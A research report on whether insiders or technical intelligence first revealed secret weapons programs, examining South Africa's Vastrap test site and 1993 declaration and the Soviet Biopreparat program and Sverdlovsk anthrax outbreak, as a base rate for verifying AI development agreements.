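# Whether insiders or technical intelligence first revealed secret weapons programs

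## What it means to be the first to reveal a secret weapons program

Since the 1970s, several governments have secretly run nuclear, biological or chemical weapons programs, often while belonging to treaties that banned them. Other governments eventually found out, sometimes because a scientist defected and sometimes because an analyst noticed an odd building on a satellite photograph. In other cases, the government running the program announced it. The question is who revealed each program first, and in particular how often it was an insider.

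Whether insiders or technical intelligence first revealed secret weapons programs now also matters to people who design agreements to limit the development of artificial intelligence, because they often count on employees to report cheating. Secret weapons programs provide the main historical record of states hiding forbidden work from one another, so anyone who wants a base rate for insiders exposing such work (how often it happened in comparable past cases) has to start there.

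In the 1950s the arms control specialists Seymour Melman and Lewis Bohn proposed "inspection by the people", in which citizens would report their own government's violations of disarmament agreements and the agreements would protect those who did. According to *Redefining Societal Verification* (2014), a study by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit, enthusiasm faded as satellites arrived but returned in the 1990s, when the physicist Joseph Rotblat took up the idea as "societal verification". NTI kept the name but dropped much of the original proposal. It wanted governments to use public data and outside experts, and did not want to turn citizens into "whistleblowers or amateur spies". The US National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) had been more supportive of whistleblowers. It suggested laws that would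 ban people from taking part in work that breaks an arms agreement, require them to report violations to an international commission, and guarantee immunity to those who did.

### What inspectors could reach under the three treaties

Most of the cases involve three treaties. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). For the first 20 years, inspectors mostly checked material and plants that the state had declared. Laura Rockwood, a lawyer at the agency from 1985 to 2013, argued in the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that this was habit rather than law, because the drafters of the standard inspection agreement had rejected a proposal to confine inspectors to whatever a state reported.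 The practice changed in 1991, when a clandestine program was discovered in Iraq. The IAEA's board then affirmed that inspectors must check that a state's declaration is complete as well as correct. In 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors wider access to information and places in the states that accept it.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. Under articles V and VI, a party that suspects another can consult with it or ask the UN Security Council to investigate (United Nations, 2025). The Soviet Union held a veto on the Council during the Cold War. The convention still lacks formal verification arrangements (CBW Events, 2026), and *Biological weapons and health security threats*, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes 2025 talks on strengthening it that ended in procedural deadlock.

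Inspectors have the most formal power under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which had 193 member states in December 2025, according to SIPRI. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), carried out more than 5,500 inspections of declared sites between 1997 and mid-2014. The OPCW's *Three Types of Inspections*, a 2014 fact sheet, describes these routine visits as cooperative and not investigative. At weapons-related sites, inspectors interview staff with a government representative in the room, so staff are unlikely to reveal a secret program. To investigate hidden sites, any member can demand a challenge inspection at any location in another member's territory. The target state has no right to refuse, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can block the inspection, within 12 hours. As of 2021, no member had requested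 one.

For much of the period, inspectors either did not exist or went where the host government sent them. For that reason alone, they will have few first detections in any count, however skilled they were.

### Who counts as an insider

An insider is a person with authorized access to a program, or to one of its suppliers, who knowingly passes information about the program to outsiders. This definition excludes several familiar kinds of source that lack either the access or the intent.

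| Source | What it is | How it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer insider | A defector, whistleblower or other insider who comes forward unrecruited | Insider, on the narrow and the broad definition |
| Recruited agent | An insider whom an intelligence service enlists and runs | Insider, on the broad definition only |
| Exile group | An opposition organization abroad that relays reports from home | Insider only if the evidence traces back to a person with access |
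| Stolen or captured documents | Files that a spy service copies or an army seizes | Not an insider, unless someone with access handed them over |
| Satellite images, intercepted communications, environmental samples | Evidence that instruments gather | Technical intelligence |
| Inspection | Examination of sites, records or materials by officials with a legal right of access | Its own category |
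| Interdiction | Stopping and searching a shipment of weapons-related goods | Its own category, with a note of who gave the tip |
| Self-declaration | A government's own disclosure, free or under pressure | Its own category |

There are two definitions because volunteers and recruited agents are evidence for different things. Volunteers decide to speak, but recruited agents speak because an intelligence service found and cultivated them. Part of the credit for an agent's disclosures therefore belongs to the service, and a scheme that only protects whistleblowers would not reproduce such disclosures.

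Exile groups are the hardest sources to classify. They seldom say where their information comes from, and it might come from an engineer in the program, a villager who lives near the site, or a foreign intelligence service that wants the news out without its name attached. Stolen files are also hard to classify. If a spy service copies a nuclear official's hard drive while he is at dinner, the material comes from inside the program, but the official is not an insider source, because he did not choose to reveal it. The same is true of a scientist who talks too freely on a tapped telephone.

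Staff who answer inspectors' questions are another borderline case. When South Africa declared its dismantled bombs in 1993, it gave the IAEA a list of the people involved and let inspectors interview former managers and workers. Those people had access and knew what they were doing, but they spoke with their government's permission after the secret was out, so their accounts belong under self-declaration and inspection. A worker who told inspectors something the government wanted hidden would be an insider.

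### What instruments can and cannot pick up

How much insiders matter depends on how well other ways of detecting a program work, which varies with what a state is hiding. A plutonium program is hard to conceal. The National Academies calculated that a reactor making about 80 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for roughly ten bombs by the IAEA's measure, gives off some 250 megawatts of heat, about as much as a small city. Infrared sensors on satellites can detect this heat. Extracting the plutonium from spent fuel also releases krypton-85, a gas that air samplers can detect more than 100 kilometers downwind.

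Uranium enrichment by centrifuge is harder to detect. A plant with a comparable output needs around 10,000 square meters of floor and 300 kilowatts of power, so it looks like many other large commercial buildings. An IAEA expert group estimated in 1999 that a plant making 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year would leak between 0.01 and 1 gram of it. Even at the top of that range, a network of 26 air-sampling stations would cover only a tiny part of a million-square-kilometer region in the Middle East. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) called the detection of a clandestine centrifuge program "enormously difficult". Better sensors may help, though a state can adapt to them. Kemp's *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* concluded that long-term verification will have to rely on something other than environmental sensing.

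Finished weapons are even harder to detect. A building the size of a house could hold hundreds of them, their radiation can be detected from about 100 meters away at most, and very few people need to visit the site. The National Academies judged that the "surest way to locate a clandestine storage facility" is human intelligence, such as a leak by someone who knows of the hidden stock. For production, the same chapter treats technical intelligence as the principal means of detection and human sources as a supplement.

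That ranking puts human sources first for hidden stocks because the alternatives are so poor, even though a warehouse guarded by a dozen loyal people is unlikely to produce a leak. The Academies expected human sources to be more valuable against production than against storage, because production takes many more people, any of whom might talk. South Africa's secret program reportedly employed about 1,000 people over its life, though never more than 300 at once, and the Academies thought that even an experienced state would need several hundred. The Academies' judgment rests on expert reasoning and a handful of well-known leaks and defections, not on a systematic count of cases.

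### Cue, location, confirmation, disclosure

A discovery usually happens in stages. It starts with a cue, the first information an outside body gets about where to look or what to look for. Someone then has to find the site. Confirmation comes when later evidence supports a confident finding, and public disclosure comes when the activity becomes generally known, perhaps years later.

Different sources tend to do well at different stages. Acton (2014) argued in *International Verification and Intelligence* that intelligence agencies are better at finding preliminary evidence of cheating, while international inspectors are better at confirming or disproving it, since other states accept them as legitimate. Environmental sampling shows why these stages need separating. Inspectors wipe filter paper along a wall or inside a tank, and a laboratory measures the isotopes in the particles that stick.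 The method has revealed plutonium at a North Korean reprocessing plant and highly enriched uranium at an Iranian centrifuge site. The evidence is very good, but inspectors must already be in the right building to collect it, so someone else has usually told them where to look.

Analysts can also find a site long before they understand it. American analysts, who had little besides satellite and aerial photographs of Maoist China, identified the enrichment plant at Lanzhou two years before China's first nuclear test. They judged that the plant would not operate for another three years, but it supplied the uranium for that test.

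Public disclosure can come months after detection. An exile group may hold a press conference about a plant that intelligence services have been watching for months, and people then remember the group as the discoverer. The group made the plant public, which can matter a great deal politically, but the intelligence services detected it first.

### The coding rule

First detection is the moment an outside government or an inspectorate first obtains specific and correct evidence of the hidden activity. For each program, the count records who obtained that evidence, in what year, and how certain the record is. It also records the detection lag, which is the number of years from the start of the hidden activity to its first detection. Where a state hid two separate things, such as a reactor and a stock of nerve agent, each gets its own entry.

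Suppose a government starts building a secret plant in 1980. An engineer defects in 1988 and discloses its address and purpose, satellite photographs confirm the engineer's account in 1989, and newspapers print the story in 1995. The entry lists a volunteer insider as the first source, 1988 as the date, and a lag of eight years from the start of construction. It credits the satellite only with confirmation.

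"Specific" means that the evidence identifies a site, process, material or weapon in enough detail for someone to check it. General suspicion is not enough, and this threshold greatly affects the results. The National Academies called the American record good because, in every known case, US intelligence had learned of a foreign nuclear weapons effort fairly early. RAND's *Deception in Covert Nuclear Weapons Development* (2016), a doctoral dissertation, gives a less favorable account of the US record on some of the same countries. US officials knew that Iraq, South Africa and India wanted nuclear weapons and might be able to build them, but not how far each had got, and they first learned of India's 1998 test from CNN. The two assessments are compatible because officials can know that a state is trying to build a weapon without knowing its progress. The coding rule requires more than awareness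 of an effort but much less than knowledge of how far it has got.

The word "correct" excludes false alarms, meaning reports of programs or facilities that did not exist. These need a separate record, because a source that is often first but frequently wrong is less reliable than its successes suggest.

The last entry, how certain the record is, requires the most judgment. A case is firm when declassified documents, an inspectorate's findings or several independent accounts agree on the source. It is weak when the story depends on one party with a stake in it, or when the agency concerned has never said how it knew. A case counts as mixed when naming one source as first would be false precision. The National Academies, for example, trace American knowledge of the first Soviet bomb program to many unrelated sources, from very sensitive technical collection to the open literature.

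### The bias in what agencies disclose

The evidence depends on what governments and former spies have chosen to tell, and they tell some parts more fully than others. Carnegie and Carson (2019) write in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that states often want to reveal another state's violations but hold back for fear of exposing how they found out. This fear is strongest when the source is a person, because an agent whose name leaks may be shot, while the existence of spy satellites is already well known.

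The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is the standard example. At the United Nations, the United States showed photographs taken by its U-2 spy planes. The public learned only later, as War on the Rocks recounts, that Washington and London had also relied on Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer. Anyone coding the episode from the evidence public that year would have attributed the discovery to aerial photography alone.

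This kind of substitution is close to recommended practice. The National Academies considered whether the United States would dare to request an inspection if its suspicions came from a sensitive source, and concluded that it could offer corroborating evidence instead and use commercial satellite photographs to specify the location. This is sensible advice for protecting people, but it means that a satellite image in an official presentation is weak evidence that a satellite revealed the program first. The practice understates the role of insiders, and of recruited agents more than volunteers, because a defector who has reached safety can often speak openly.

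Governments also keep quiet for reasons other than protecting sources. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson used declassified American documents to show that US leaders obscured nuclear violations when they thought a program could not be stopped and that news of it would tempt other states to follow. The date a program became public is therefore a poor guide to when it was detected, and measuring to the first headline will often overstate how long detection took.

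Other incentives lead people to overstate the role of insiders. An exile group gains standing from a scoop, a defector may need asylum, and a retired intelligence officer with a memoir to sell has good reason to make the agent he ran its hero. It is hard to say which set of incentives is stronger overall, so we rate a case as low certainty when the only witness is also the one making the claim, whether the claim favors insiders or technical intelligence.

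Even careful sourcing cannot account for programs that nobody ever found. The National Academies' favorable verdict covers every *known* case, but no undiscovered ones. Insiders' share of first detections is likewise calculated only from programs that came to light, so the chance that an insider will expose a given hidden program could be a good deal lower.

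## South Africa's nuclear test site of 1977 and its declaration of 1993

South Africa secretly built and then dismantled six nuclear weapons. Outsiders found its test site in the Kalahari Desert in 1977, but they learned about the finished bombs only in March 1993, when President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that the country had already destroyed them. This report therefore counts the test site and the bombs separately. The bombs are a fairly plain case of self-declaration. How the test site was discovered is disputed, because the Soviet Union, which raised the alarm, had both satellites over the desert and a spy in the South African navy.

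### The shafts at Vastrap

The weapons work began in 1974. That year, according to *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (Kelley, 2020), the government approved work on a nuclear explosive, which it described as a tool for mining, and a first test shaft at Vastrap, a remote spot in the Kalahari. Robert Kelley, an American weapons engineer, examined the program for the IAEA in 1993. South Africa had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its pilot enrichment plant outside IAEA inspection, so inspectors had no right to visit the plant or the shafts.

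American analysts had followed the enrichment plant for years, often through South African press reports and officials' remarks. Declassified documents in *U.S. Intelligence and the South African Bomb* (Richelson, 2006) show how little evidence they had of weapons work. In a September 1976 weekly, the CIA noted that a South African official had talked of having to make an atom bomb, but added that there was no convincing evidence of a weapons program.

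The Soviet Union alerted the United States on 6 August 1977, when a Soviet representative delivered a message from its leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to President Jimmy Carter. Brezhnev wrote that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari and, according to the National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa's Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023), asked for "energetic efforts" to stop it. He wrote to James Callaghan, the British prime minister, on 8 August. History News Network's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR*, a summary of a Telegraph article on British files, dates a Soviet satellite's discovery of the site to about a week earlier and gives the depth of the two shafts as 750 feet.

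The same summary suggests that the Americans already had similar images, but Washington's own papers suggest otherwise. On 10 August, Warren Christopher, the acting secretary of state, drafted a reply to Brezhnev stating that the United States had "no evidence" of test preparations and asking for the site's coordinates, size and layout (Christopher, 1977, *Response to Soviet Message on South Africa*). A letter to an adversary might conceal what its writer knows, but a draft cable to the American ambassador in Pretoria a few days later conceded that the South Africans were further along than Washington had realized. American satellites may well have photographed Vastrap before August without anyone recognizing what it was.

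Once the Americans knew where to look, they confirmed the Soviet report within days. On 13 August Farley (1977), a State Department official, judged in *The South African Nuclear Test Issue* that South Africa had probably built an underground test facility. The next day a US State Department cable to Paris, *South African Nuclear Test Issue* (1977), credited "technical intelligence" with confirming the Soviet report. An American light aircraft with a long-range camera also flew over the site on 14 August, according to van Aswegen's *Dieter Felix Gerhardt* (2023). Farley had written his memorandum by then, and Richelson credits a satellite with the confirming images.

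The Soviet Union was right about the Vastrap test site, but its claim that South Africa was completing a nuclear weapon, which Christopher's draft repeats, was premature. Kelley reports that the first device planned for Vastrap was meant for a dry run and contained natural uranium, which cannot produce a nuclear explosion. The evidence still meets the coding rule because it identified a particular place and its correct purpose.

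Pressure on South Africa built quickly. Farley proposed asking France, the main supplier of South Africa's nuclear power program, to join a demand for an on-site inspection. He also proposed threatening to end all American nuclear cooperation if Pretoria refused. Britain, France and West Germany joined the diplomatic effort. The Wilson Center's *Spies in South Africa* recounts that CIA analysts thought the effort would fail because they saw no credible threat that would deter the South Africans and expected threats to backfire. Yet South Africa called off the test, and a cable from the South African Department of Foreign Affairs (1977) to its embassies included an assurance that no nuclear explosive testing "of any kind" would take place.

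*Turns Out We Came Closer Than We Knew* (Pierce, 2023) reports that Carter noted that his main goal was to prevent a test, and that the South Africans could lie about their plans if they needed to "save face". His national security adviser rejected a demand to dismantle the site as "too much to ask". So the discovery stopped a test, but it did not end the program or get an inspector into Vastrap.

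### Did Dieter Gerhardt tell Moscow first?

Dieter Gerhardt, a South African naval officer, spied for the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, for about 20 years, until American and British agents arrested him in New York in January 1983. He liaised between the armed forces and Armscor, the state arms manufacturer. Van Aswegen reports that Gerhardt knew the atomic scientists had obtained gun barrels from the navy for their devices. Gerhardt also arranged a visit to Vastrap. He was therefore an insider with access to the program and to one of its suppliers, although he also broke into colleagues' safes for papers he had no right to see.

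Van Aswegen makes the strongest claim for Gerhardt. He writes that the Soviets moved a spy satellite over Vastrap as a direct result of Gerhardt's report, and that Gerhardt's foreknowledge was the only reason either superpower looked there. *Dieter Gerhardt Spy Case Special Edition*, a study van Aswegen and Volker made with Gerhardt's cooperation, contains the same claim in almost the same words. According to the Wilson Center, by contrast, satellite images first alerted the Soviets, and a naval officer working for Soviet military intelligence then confirmed them on the ground.

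Gerhardt's own account is consistent with either his information or the satellite images coming first. In 2000 he told his story to an Israeli journalist, and *Treasons of conscience* (Bergman, 2000) reports that he photographed the test field and sent the pictures to Moscow. Bergman attributes the Soviet leaders' alarm both to Gerhardt's information and to "data picked up by their spy satellites", without saying which came first. If Gerhardt's information had led the Soviets to direct the satellite over Vastrap, this was an obvious occasion to mention it, though he may never have known what prompted the pass. Brezhnev's approach to Carter, which nobody had coordinated with Gerhardt, surprised him and set off a hunt for the leak in South Africa.

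There are also reasons to be careful with van Aswegen's article. He names William Edmondson as the American ambassador in August 1977, but Farley's memorandum names William Bowdler. He also says Gerhardt gave only one interview, in 2011, although Bergman's interview with him had appeared 11 years earlier and van Aswegen's article reproduces several quotations from it. Much of his evidence comes from the South African security services, including a former head of counterintelligence. People in those services might prefer to blame a master spy for the discovery. Kelley instead blames the atomic scientists, who were unused to military security and took poor precautions.

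The evidence that a satellite found the test site is not much stronger. The New York Times reported at the time that Brezhnev's message did not indicate any intelligence source (the story ran in New Zealand as NZPA's *S.A. action eases East-West strain*). An American official inferred that the Soviets had improved their satellite cameras. Richelson later summarized the message as disclosing a satellite discovery, but Christopher's draft reply mentions only that the Soviet Union "has information". Some of the confidence in the satellite version may therefore come from an American guess. Even if the message had explicitly mentioned a satellite, that would prove little, because the Soviets had an agent to protect.

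Two other details suggest that a person was involved, though not necessarily as the first source. The Americans had capable satellites but did not recognize the site until Moscow told them about it, so a Soviet analyst might have needed a tip too. And by Gerhardt's account, South African counterintelligence listed him as a suspect in 1977 but removed him because the Soviets had received material he supposedly could not have seen. Gerhardt thought his safe-breaking explained this, but another agent might also explain it. The Wilson Center mentions a Polish intelligence officer who worked at Armscor for nearly 15 years.

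Gerhardt's 1983 trial might have settled the order of events, but the judge held it behind closed doors and sealed the record. The court sat for 43 days and heard 124 witnesses. Gerhardt died on 8 July 2026 and can no longer clarify the matter. *Dieter Gerhardt* (Lategan, 2026) reports that his widow Ruth, who had been his courier, complained to a reporter that many of the "so-called authoritative sources" on him were full of mistakes. A tribute from the South African Communist Party (SACP, 2026) called his intelligence invaluable but did not mention the test site.

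If Gerhardt's report came first, an insider made the first detection and the satellite only confirmed it; otherwise, technical intelligence detected the site first. The evidence does not support a confident choice, so the count lists Vastrap as mixed, with low certainty, and any total should be calculated both ways. The detection lag is about three years from the approval of the shaft in either case, because Van Aswegen also dates Gerhardt's visit to 1977.

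Gerhardt counts as an insider only under the broad definition, although the case is close. Van Aswegen says Gerhardt walked into the Soviet embassy in London in 1963 and offered his services. Gerhardt said he first approached South African communists, while their party says Bram Fischer, one of its leaders, recruited him. In the first two accounts he volunteered, but by 1977 the GRU had trained, paid and directed him for more than a decade, and van Aswegen describes the nuclear program as the GRU's main assignment for him.

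### What the ANC and its allies knew

The African National Congress (ANC), the banned movement that later came to power, had its own source on the nuclear program, the South African scholar Renfrew Christie. He studied how cheap electricity, produced with forced labor, helped the country enrich uranium. He gave his findings to the ANC, according to the obituary *He played a key role in ending apartheid South Africa's secret weapons*. The security police arrested him in 1979, three months after he returned home to lecture and do more research. Daily Maverick, a South African news outlet, judged that later events had proved him correct.

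His findings still do not count as a first detection, because he gave them to a liberation movement rather than an outside government or inspectorate. Uranium enrichment itself was also no longer secret by then, though its purpose was. South Africa had announced a new enrichment process in 1970, and its prime minister said in 1975 that the pilot plant was running.

Campaigners abroad published a good deal, mostly about foreign help. The World Campaign Against Military and Nuclear Collaboration with South Africa pressed for the country's expulsion from the IAEA. The Wilson Center found that much of the language in the campaign's publications had appeared earlier in East German propaganda about West German involvement. British diplomats who checked a 1965 East German report found few verifiable facts in it.

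Intelligence officials could also dismiss such work too easily. In August 1978 a CIA reviewer wrote that the book *The Nuclear Axis* contained statements known or believed to be "utterly false". One of them concerned the likely enrichment process, but Richelson notes that the CIA itself had held a similar view only a few years before. These publications were right to suspect South Africa's intentions, but their suspicions and claims of foreign help were not a first detection of a test site or a weapon.

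### The bombs that outsiders did not count

After Vastrap, the program became harder to detect. The embarrassed government moved the weapons work from the scientists to Armscor. Armscor's contractor built a new plant called Circle, hidden inside a vehicle testing center, and ran it under stricter security. South Africa's gun-type bombs, which fire one piece of highly enriched uranium down a barrel into another, also helped keep the program hidden. Engineers can trust this design without a nuclear test, so the country could build an arsenal without an explosion that instruments might detect.

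On 22 September 1979 an American Vela satellite recorded a double flash over the South Atlantic. Richelson says this signal had accompanied nuclear tests in more than 40 earlier cases. Air sampling and seismic records did not confirm a test, according to the National Security Archive's *Vela Incident* (2016), and US intelligence never established whether the flash was a nuclear test or, if so, whose.

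Other American intelligence on the program became sparse after 1977. Eight months after the discovery, American analysts were "still far from certain" what the South Africans were doing, according to the interagency memorandum *South Africa's Nuclear Options and Decisionmaking Structures*. In March 1983 the CIA circulated new information that, Richelson writes, almost certainly came from a human source. It dealt largely with the program's past, and the CIA had no direct intelligence on weapons development after August 1977. Gerhardt is a possible source because he had been arrested and interrogated in New York less than three months earlier, but the documents do not name the source.

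By October 1984 CIA analysts believed, almost correctly, that South Africa had stockpiled components for several test devices or early weapons. Kelley dates two prototypes to 1979 and 1982. A safety defect then delayed production, and the engineers finished most of the usable weapons in 1988 and 1989. The program ultimately produced one demonstration device, five complete weapons and one unfinished device. De Klerk's figure of six includes the demonstration device. In the preface to Kelley's study, SIPRI's director, Dan Smith, notes that most analysts in the 1980s assumed the program existed. But American intelligence never established how many weapons there were or what state they were in.

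The finished arsenal therefore counts as a self-declaration in 1993. The detection lag is 14 years from the first device in 1979, or 19 from the 1974 decision. It could be much shorter if Moscow knew more than it has revealed. Van Aswegen claims that Gerhardt sold the GRU every document on the weapons program. If so, a recruited agent may have reported the first prototypes within three or four years. But Gerhardt was in prison when South Africa completed most of its bombs, so he could not have reported on the finished arsenal.

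### The declaration and how inspectors checked it

De Klerk had the weapons dismantled before he disclosed them. After workers had melted down the highly enriched uranium, South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. It then declared its uranium to the IAEA, including hundreds of kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, but did not have to explain why it had produced this material. The stockpile strongly suggested a weapons program, which De Klerk confirmed on 24 March 1993. The CIA's *South Africa* (1993), a brief from the next day, noted that the treaty did not require him to reveal past work and judged that press reports and scrutiny at home and abroad had probably forced him to do so. The suspicions that outsiders had held since 1977 may have contributed to the disclosure.

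IAEA teams of about 12 people made three main visits between April and August 1993. Most of the inspectors used production records to reconstruct how much uranium the enrichment plant had made, then compared that total with what South Africa now held. A shortfall could have meant that the government had kept back a bomb or sent uranium abroad. The others investigated the weapons work by visiting its sites, interviewing staff, and accounting for special materials such as tungsten. They also checked that South Africa had destroyed the weapons or made them harmless. Only Kelley had the clearance to examine the bomb designs, so he conducted every interview in which South Africans revealed design details.

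South Africa barred questions about foreign suppliers and delivery systems. Kelley says that in private conversation, staff occasionally told inspectors more than their government had allowed. The inspectors found the uranium accounts generally consistent with the declaration.

In 1992 a CIA assessment questioned whether South Africa had declared all its enriched uranium, while the State Department's intelligence bureau thought it too early to judge. The bureau noted that South Africa had reportedly kept poor operating records, which would leave gaps in the accounts even if the government was honest. Richelson found that no evidence of deception had emerged since apartheid ended and a new government with no reason to protect the old one took over.

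The check would be hard to repeat today because the IAEA kept the detailed records of the visits to itself and then lost most of them. Someone found part of the collection in 2008, but a file clerk destroyed it the following year.

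## The Soviet biological weapons program, 1973 to 1992

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it in April 1972, and then broke it. In 1973 it founded Biopreparat, which developed biological weapons behind a civilian front. The director of one of Biopreparat's institutes defected to Britain in 1989 and described the program. Western governments had suspected a violation for more than a decade, mainly because of an anthrax outbreak in 1979, so whether this case is coded as first revealed by an insider depends on how much they knew before he arrived.

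### Biopreparat and its cover stories

Soviet work on biological weapons began in 1928. Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016) describes a program struggling by the late 1960s. Senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made it unimportant, and the agronomist Trofim Lysenko had used Stalin's backing to suppress genetics. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, then persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering could produce better weapons. A secret decree started the modern program in 1971 and another created Biopreparat in 1973, according to Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (2025). Biopreparat ran just under 40 facilities, many of which also made veterinary and pharmaceutical products for sale.

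Estimates of the workforce vary widely, partly because they count different people. *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons*, an Irish Times obituary of the 1989 defector, mentions several thousand scientists and technicians. Smithson, who interviewed more than 100 of the program's scientists, gives about 30,000 weapons staff in Biopreparat and about 65,000 in the whole program, including the military and the agriculture ministry. The fullest history of the program, by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, also gives 65,000, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly.

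Far fewer people officially knew what the work was for. University of Maryland slides (2013) on Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book describe layered cover stories, which the program called legends. The outer legend was that an institute did civilian research, and the inner one was that it worked on defenses against biological attack. Only staff with a special clearance were told that the work was offensive. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, 30 of 4,200 employees had that clearance. If the same proportion held for all of Biopreparat's weapons staff, about 200 people would have had it. Many others must have guessed, and Igor Domaradski, a senior scientist in the program, said that only an infant could have missed the purpose.

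People who knew or guessed about the program had almost nobody to tell. Smithson describes closed cities left off maps, constant KGB surveillance, and a press that printed nothing without a censor's approval. Only a handful of the most trusted scientists could travel abroad. Many scientists objected to the work but believed they could not quit safely.

Public whistleblowers on biological weapons are rare in other countries too. Brian Martin (2007), who has studied the suppression of dissent for decades and talked with hundreds of whistleblowers, could think of few prominent ones in this field. He warned that this didn't mean there was little to expose, and guessed that insiders know of 10 or 100 cases for every one that becomes public. Most of his examples come from democracies, where reprisals more often mean losing a job than going to prison, so the absence of whistleblowers from a closed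 Soviet city is even weaker evidence that nothing was wrong.

### What satellites and newspapers had shown by 1979

American intelligence got some early knowledge of the program from human sources. In 1945 US forces captured two German officers who had collected reports from Soviet prisoners of war, some of whom had worked at military sites. Zilinskas considers much of this information worthwhile, though some of it was wrong. By 1969 the CIA thought the Soviet Union had some ability to retaliate with biological weapons but was unlikely to use them first.

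According to *Nuclear Blindness* (1999), Western governments went "to sleep" about the danger of biological weapons after the United States gave up its own in 1969 and the Biological Weapons Convention followed. Some analysts kept watching. In September 1975, six months after the convention took effect, a British newspaper reported suspicions that the Soviet Union was violating it, and a report in June 1976 put the number of suspect plants at six. These suspicions came from satellite photographs.

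Photographs could show that a plant existed but not what it produced. Biological weapons plants have few distinctive external features, Smithson notes, and the same fermenters can make vaccines or anthrax. The images from the 1970s therefore do not count as a first detection, even where analysts had identified the right buildings.

### The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million in the Urals that was largely closed to foreigners. The news reached the West through emigres. A Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt printed a short report in October, and that month the CIA recorded an emigre's account of 40 to 60 deaths after an accident at a biological warfare institute.

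According to declassified records in Wampler and Blanton's *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (2001), the CIA already knew of a suspect installation in Sverdlovsk but found the evidence insufficient to blame it for the deaths. As more reports came in, analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from that spring. They found roadblocks and what might have been decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military base, and signs that the Soviet defense minister had visited the city. As at Vastrap, American instruments had collected relevant evidence, but nobody recognized it until a human source prompted a second look.

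By March 1980 the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought the evidence pointed "strongly to an illegal store of biological agents". Its assessment that month relied on four Soviet informants. Smithson identifies the most important as a physician who had spoken with doctors treating the victims. The physician knew about the patients but not about the work inside the base, and so was not an insider.

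Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Carter administration rejected that explanation outright, as Beecher reported in *US rejects Soviet anthrax claim* (1980), but the dispute lasted another 12 years. The convention allows research on vaccines and other defenses, so a leak of anthrax from a military laboratory did not prove a violation. The amount mattered because a gram might have come from vaccine research, but kilograms implied production. Wampler and Blanton report that in 1986 the Defense Intelligence Agency publicly estimated the amount at up to 10 kilograms.

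The witnesses also had mostly second-hand knowledge. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to review the evidence. Deaths had continued for nearly two months, so American analysts supposed that some victims had inhaled spores and others had later eaten contaminated meat. Meselson doubted the informants' accounts because they contained no evidence of intestinal anthrax. An American professor who was living in Sverdlovsk that April said he had noticed nothing extraordinary.

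The Reagan administration weakened its case by pairing Sverdlovsk with "yellow rain", a supposed fungal toxin that it accused Soviet allies of using in Southeast Asia. Investigators, including Meselson, later found that charge unsubstantiated. According to the University of Maryland slides, the Soviet program never produced such toxins, so yellow rain counts as a false alarm. The accusation came from refugees' descriptions of attacks, laboratory reports of toxins in samples, and messages about Soviet chemical inspections in Laos that American listening posts intercepted.

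In 1988 Soviet physicians visited the United States and presented their account of the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. They described 96 cases, 79 of them intestinal and 17 of the skin, with 64 deaths. Meselson called the account plausible and told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported it.

### How Meselson and colleagues traced the spores

Meselson changed his mind after the Soviet Union collapsed and Russia let him investigate. He led a team to the city in June 1992 and August 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team reconstructed the outbreak from a government list of the dead, gravestones, autopsy notes, and interviews with survivors and relatives. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) lists 77 patients, 66 of whom had died.

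The team knew both the home and the workplace of 66 of the 77 patients. It worked out where each had probably been during the day in the first week of April, and placed 60 of them in a narrow strip about 4 kilometers long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometers away.

Meselson and colleagues dated the release partly from the movements of five army reservists, who lived and worked outside the strip but had attended classes at a base within it, starting on Monday 2 April. The wind blew along the strip for most of that day and did not do so again before the first patients fell ill on 4 April. The researchers concluded that the spores had escaped from Compound 19 on 2 April and that the victims had inhaled them.

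They also estimated how much had escaped. About 2 percent of the workers in a ceramics workshop 2.8 kilometers downwind had died. If a dose of 8,000 spores kills half the people who inhale it, and people vary widely in susceptibility, then a dose of about nine spores kills 2 percent. A standard model of how a plume spreads gives a release of 4 billion spores, which weigh a few milligrams. If the lethal dose is higher and everyone is equally susceptible, the estimate rises 150-fold, to nearly a gram.

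American weapons experts ridiculed these figures. Published estimates range from milligrams to 10 kilograms, and Smithson's is about 100 grams. Meselson and colleagues established where the anthrax came from, but wrote that what work was done at the compound and what caused the release "remains to be learned". People who had worked in the program later explained that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter on a vent at an anthrax production plant.

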